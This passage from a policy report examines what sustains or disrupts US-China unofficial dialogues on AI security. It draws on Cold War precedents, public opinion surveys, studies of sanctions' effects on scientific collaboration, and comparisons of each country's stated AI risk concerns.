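| Beijing and Hawaii nuclear dialogue | Pentagon | Ran from 2004 to 2019 |
| Arms control talks between US and Chinese scientists | US National Academies | Began in 1988 and still running in 2020 |
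| Dartmouth Conferences | Ford and Kettering foundations | Stopped from 1964 to 1969; full conferences lapsed in 1990 and resumed in 2014 |

The three series that depended on an American government department all ended, while the two with private or scientific backing lasted longer. Five cases are too few to prove much, and governments tend to fund the talks with the most sensitive subjects and the most serving officials, which are also the most likely to be disrupted. But the connection is clear in the Pentagon's case, because the agency that paid for the meetings answered to a government that wanted official talks and could end the series by withdrawing funding.

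The Brookings and CISS series is more like Dartmouth in that its funding is private, so the Pentagon has no grant to withdraw. The series has less protection in Beijing, where permission matters as much as it did in Moscow. Approval from top leaders helped Dartmouth begin, but leaders can withdraw their approval, and a private donor cannot prevent that.

It also matters whom the sanctions hit. In 2018 Washington sanctioned a department whose predecessor had sent officers to the nuclear talks. Most American listings in AI have targeted companies with nobody in the main security dialogue. The listing of BAAI, which had helped to host IDAIS in Beijing, is closer to the 2018 case.

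A broad or changing subject probably helps. Dartmouth covered the whole relationship between the superpowers, so its members could turn to arms control or regional wars when needed. The nuclear series had a narrower subject, and its discussions had become repetitive after ten years. AI changes so fast that experts have something new to discuss at almost every meeting.

The older cases are least helpful for understanding commercial pressure. Nuclear scientists mostly work for governments, and the Soviet Union had no companies comparable to Alibaba, with American investors, customers and suppliers to lose. An AI engineer may have much more to fear from a blacklist than a weapons scientist did, and none of these earlier series of talks depended on people in the engineer's position taking part.

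## Evidence from opinion surveys and joint research

Participants in the AI talks often blame falling trust but rarely say whose trust has fallen. Pollsters in both countries have asked the public about trust, and researchers have studied what happened to scientists with ties to the rival country. Many of these scientists, like AI engineers today, risked losing grants, jobs or visas.

### American opinion of China

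American opinion of China fell sharply around the time the AI talks began, and has partly recovered since 2023. In telephone surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of adults with a favourable opinion dropped from 38 per cent in spring 2018 to 26 per cent a year later. Pew then switched to a standing panel, whose members gave less favourable answers, so the later figures form a separate series. Silver and Clancy (2026), in *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years*, report that this series fell to 14 per cent in 2023 and had risen to 27 per cent by March 2026, when Pew polled 3,507 adults. When Pew asked 8,512 adults in January 2026 whether China was a partner, a competitor or an enemy, 60 per cent chose competitor and 28 per cent chose enemy.

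The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a think tank, asks Americans to rate their feelings about China from 0 to 100. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026) reports an average of 39 in July 2026, up from a record low of 26 in 2024. In the same survey, 57 per cent preferred friendly cooperation and engagement, while 40 per cent wanted to limit the growth of China's power. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2025) had also found a majority for cooperation the previous summer.

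Most of the past year's improvement in American views of China came from Democrats. Among Republicans who support Trump's "Make America Great Again" movement, 63 per cent still want to limit China's power. The administration that decides on visas and blacklists therefore answers to the voters least friendly to China, although Trump has been seeking better relations with Xi.

Americans can feel warmer towards China without trusting it. In another Council survey, *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations*, 37 per cent called China a rival and 21 per cent an adversary, while only 18 per cent called it a necessary partner and 2 per cent an ally.

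### Chinese opinion of the United States

The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) runs an opinion survey, and Xiao Qian and Dong Ting are among its authors. *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025) draws on 2,000 valid online responses from July and September 2025. Average favourability towards the United States was 2.38 out of 5, the highest in the survey's three years. Part of the increase could come from the questionnaire, because CISS added neutral answers to some questions in 2025 and had to adjust the older results to match.

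Suspicion of American motives largely persisted despite the recovery. About 79 per cent of respondents agreed that the United States was trying to contain China's development, and only 13 per cent thought it wanted healthy competition.

A survey by the Carter Center, an American non-profit organisation, and Emory University found opinion moving the other way in late 2025. The Center's *Threat and Opportunity* compares 1,428 responses from July and August with 2,506 collected between 27 October 2025 and 1 January 2026. Feelings towards the United States cooled slightly, and the share who saw it as a threat to China's national security rose by 12 percentage points.

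| Public | Measure | Earlier result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | Favourable opinion of China | 14% (2023) | 27% (March 2026) |
| American | China is an enemy | 42% (2024) | 28% (January 2026) |
| American | Feelings towards China, 0–100 | 26 (August 2024) | 39 (July 2026) |
| Chinese | Favourability towards the US, out of 5 | 1.85 (2024) | 2.38 (July and September 2025) |
| Chinese | Feelings towards the US, 0–100 | 37 (July–August 2025) | 34 (October 2025–January 2026) |
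| Chinese | The US is a security threat | 61% (July–August 2025) | 73% (October 2025–January 2026) |

Both Chinese surveys may be right, because they were conducted at different times. CISS stopped collecting answers on 11 September 2025, before Washington extended its Entity List rules to affiliates and Beijing imposed its October controls. The Carter Center's second wave came after those measures, though it also ran through the truce that followed. Its first wave was a pilot to test the questions, which makes comparison between the two waves less reliable.

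A fall of three points out of 100 is small. In an experiment within the CISS survey, reading news reports about trade changed ratings of the United States by more than that. People who first read negative reports rated it at 35 out of 100, compared with 41 for those who read nothing and 48 for those who read positive reports. The rise in the share who saw a threat is harder to dismiss.

CISS also asked respondents how much various dangers threatened China. Competition with the United States scored highest, at 3.60 out of 5, and "technological blockade and decoupling" scored 3.28. Uncontrolled general or superintelligent AI scored only 2.86. The Chinese public seems to share the priorities of the specialists in Karman Lucero's account, who saw AI risks as remote and American controls as immediate. Even so, 71 per cent of the Carter Center's respondents saw a common interest with the United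 States in global security, and 68 per cent saw one in technological innovation, both of which AI security talks cover.

### Public opinion and the pace of the talks

Public hostility does not appear to have made talks between the Brookings and CISS teams harder to hold. The teams met three times in 2024, more than in any other year so far, even though the share of Americans who called China an enemy peaked that year. They did not meet more often when American opinion warmed in 2025 and 2026.

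Sanctions and public hostility do not always rise together. American opinion of China improved during the tariff war of 2025, and Chinese respondents' favourability towards the United States rose in the CISS survey over a period that included tariffs above 100 per cent. "Tension" can therefore mean public hostility, hostile governments or new restrictions, which moved in different directions in some years.

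The trust of the experts and officials themselves matters much more, but there appears to be no published survey of it. A useful one would ask members of both delegations, before and after a new sanction, whether they believed what their counterparts told them and whether their employers still wanted them to attend. The hosts could run it, since both already poll the public. Brookings co-sponsored the newest American survey, *Survey of American Public Opinion on China* (Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, 2026), and Ryan Hass, a member of the AI dialogue, co-wrote it.

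That survey, which 1,022 people completed between 25 September and 5 October 2026, may help explain how private contact survives. According to EconoTimes' *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds* (2026), Americans in both parties disliked the Chinese government but had favourable views of the Chinese people. In the Center for International Security and Strategy's 2024 survey, Chinese respondents likewise directed their negative feelings at the US government and not at ordinary Americans. If experts think the same way, Chinese and American teams could get on well while both complained about distrust between their governments.

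### Scientists with ties to China

More is known about scientists, because their publications, grants and CVs leave a record. Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, a working paper that they revised in May 2025, used such records up to 2019. Their results are therefore history, from before most of the AI restrictions. They compared ethnically Chinese students and researchers with others in the same fields, before and after relations began to worsen in 2016. This method, called difference-in-differences, works as follows:

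effect = (change among ethnically Chinese people) − (change among everyone else)

Subtracting the second change removes trends that affected both groups, such as a general decline in the appeal of American universities.

In a sample of about 129,000 doctoral students, ethnically Chinese students became 3.5 percentage points less likely to enrol in the United States relative to other students, a drop of about 15 per cent from the average rate. More of them went to other English-speaking countries. Ethnically Chinese researchers already working in the United States published 8 to 11 per cent less than expected and were 10 per cent more likely to stop publishing. Researchers in China who had relied on American science lost little or no output.

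Formal rules explain only part of this. Many of the effects began around 2016, two years before the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme of investigations into suspected theft of research and trade secrets. The effects also appeared among ethnically Chinese scientists from third countries and people who were probably Chinese Americans. Flynn and colleagues cite earlier research that found no increase in student visa refusals large enough to explain the fall in enrolment. They conclude that people stayed away mainly because they felt unwelcome or feared for their reputations.

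This is good evidence that political tension can drive people away before any rule applies to them. It is weaker evidence about the effect of sanctions, because the study treats rhetoric, policy and public hostility after 2016 as a single shock. The study also infers ethnicity from names, and its student data come from CVs that people chose to post online.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, tracked two groups of established scientists into the 2020s. The first group was 6,926 researchers in the United States who had written at least three papers with Chinese co-authors between 2009 and 2013. The comparison group was 13,685 similar researchers whose foreign co-authors had all come from other countries. Before 2019 the two groups were equally likely to keep publishing. By the end of 2021, 92 per cent of the first group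 and 95 per cent of the comparison group were still active. The first group also received 17.5 per cent less federal funding a year.

Many scientists changed research topics, and on average those who did lost less money. But changing topics did not protect scientists who worked in the most sensitive fields, were of Asian descent, or were early in their careers. The same may be true of dialogues, since a group that discusses farming and healthcare can avoid suspicion more easily than one that has to discuss AI and weapons.

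The funding gap does not show whether these scientists stopped talking to Chinese colleagues. Agencies may have rejected more of their proposals, or the scientists may have submitted fewer. The study also attributes the whole difference between the two groups after 2019 to tension between the countries, although the pandemic may have affected research with China differently from research with countries such as France.

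### Universities on the Entity List

*The impact of Economic Sanctions towards China-US Scientific Collaboration* (Lu and Xiao, 2025) comes closer than either study to isolating the effect of a blacklist. It examines more than 300,000 papers from seven Chinese universities that have historical ties to the defence industry and were all on the Entity List by the end of 2020. The number of papers with American co-authors increased until 2019 and then declined sharply, while papers with partners in China or in other foreign countries kept increasing.

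That contrast weakens the most obvious alternative explanation, the pandemic, which should have disrupted work with Europeans too. However, Lu and Xiao did not compare the seven with similar Chinese universities that Washington had not listed. If those universities also lost American co-authors after 2019, the cause was probably the wider deterioration in relations. Lu and Xiao call their findings preliminary and say they have not yet estimated a causal effect.

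One of the seven, the Beijing Institute of Technology, had a professor on the Chinese team that CISS named in 2024. A listed university can evidently lose many joint papers and still send someone to a closed meeting. A joint paper may need shared equipment, data and grants, while a policy discussion needs only a person who is willing and allowed to travel.

Funding restrictions may become a bigger obstacle. *NSF's China-related Entity Ban Severely Undermines China-US Sci-Tech Cooperation* (Tang, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, reports that the US National Science Foundation plans to bar its grant holders, starting in fiscal year 2027, from working on funded projects with organizations on the Entity List or the 1260H list. The ban would cover Alibaba and Baidu. The Pentagon is already barred from funding fundamental research with anyone on its list of problematic institutions,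 according to The Standard's *US blacklists Fudan Shanghai Jiao Tong universities over national security fears*.

A third proposal, from the White House budget office, could restrict federally funded research with China much more broadly. Zhu (2026) reports in China Daily that the Senate voted in August to block it until 11 December. Unlike an Entity List entry, these rules apply directly to joint research, so the existing studies could underestimate their effects. A professor who gave up a joint project to protect a grant could still legally attend a Track 2 meeting, but would have lost one way of getting to know the Chinese participants.

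### Joint papers on AI safety

Joint work on AI safety held up well through the first years of restrictions. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) counts the foreign co-authors of American AI safety researchers. China overtook Britain as the largest source in 2017 and stayed ahead in every later year counted. Still, most American papers on AI safety had no foreign co-authors.

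The lead lasted through the China Initiative, the blacklisting of Huawei and SenseTime, and the pandemic, so sanctions had not quickly ended private contact among AI researchers. But Bucknall and colleagues left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete. Their count therefore ends less than three months after the first broad chip controls of October 2022, and well before Washington listed Zhipu and BAAI. Because papers take months to write, hardly any in the count could reflect the chip controls.

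Writing a joint paper is also easier than holding a closed meeting. Two researchers can do it by email without asking a ministry for permission to travel, and the export rules that constrain private technical talks mostly don't cover publishable research. So there could be many joint papers even if engineers avoid the conversations that the talks are meant to provide.

### Shared concerns about AI

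Several studies have compared what the two countries say about AI risk. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected 44 Chinese and American laws, standards, policy papers and company documents in April 2024. They read the documents in the original languages, marked the passages on each risk and graded the overlap between the two countries as strong, moderate or weak. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. For example, official standards in both countries call for giving people more information about the AI systems they use.

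Siddiqui and colleagues excluded international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people, so the agreement they found is less likely to be just diplomatic politeness. But grading overlap requires judgement, and they did not formally measure how consistently different readers coded the documents. They also collected about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones, and much of the American material came from a Biden executive order that Trump has since revoked.

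Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, gathered public statements about the worst dangers of AI. Scientists in both countries had warned about AI that improves itself rapidly or escapes human control. Under a Chinese standard, developers were to watch for systems able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify". The standard also listed content that violates socialist values as a main security risk, and Wasil and Durgin found no American equivalent.

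Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their examples cannot show how many experts hold these views. They also quote Zhang Ya-Qin and Yoshua Bengio, who helped to start IDAIS, and several joint statements that IDAIS produced, so some of the agreement they found may be a result of unofficial dialogue. A similar caution applies to the two more recent papers, because Saad Siddiqui, a lead author of both, works at the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS and has an interest in finding common ground.

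These comparisons measure shared interest, not trust. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 is stronger evidence of shared interest than any comparison of documents, because both governments made a commitment, though a vague one.

### From large samples to a small meeting

The hosts of a closed meeting choose a few dozen participants, partly for their willingness to come. Many are retired officials or senior professors who don't need federal grants and whose governments already know them. Survey averages for thousands of scientists probably overstate the danger to this group, and polls of the general public are even less informative about it.

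How scientists withdrew may be a better guide to the AI talks than how many did. Flynn and colleagues found that people pulled back before the formal rules arrived, including people with no professional ties to China. If AI experts behave the same way, their absences from the talks would not closely follow new sanctions listings, and comparing the dates of sanctions and meetings would miss much of the harm.

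The studies also suggest who is most likely to be absent from the talks. Early-career researchers and those of Asian descent were the least successful at protecting their funding, and attrition was concentrated in fields that include computing. Young AI researchers in the United States who speak Chinese belong to several of these groups. They could supply the technical knowledge that Camp and Bachman found lacking in most dialogues, but they have more to lose by attending than retired military officers do.
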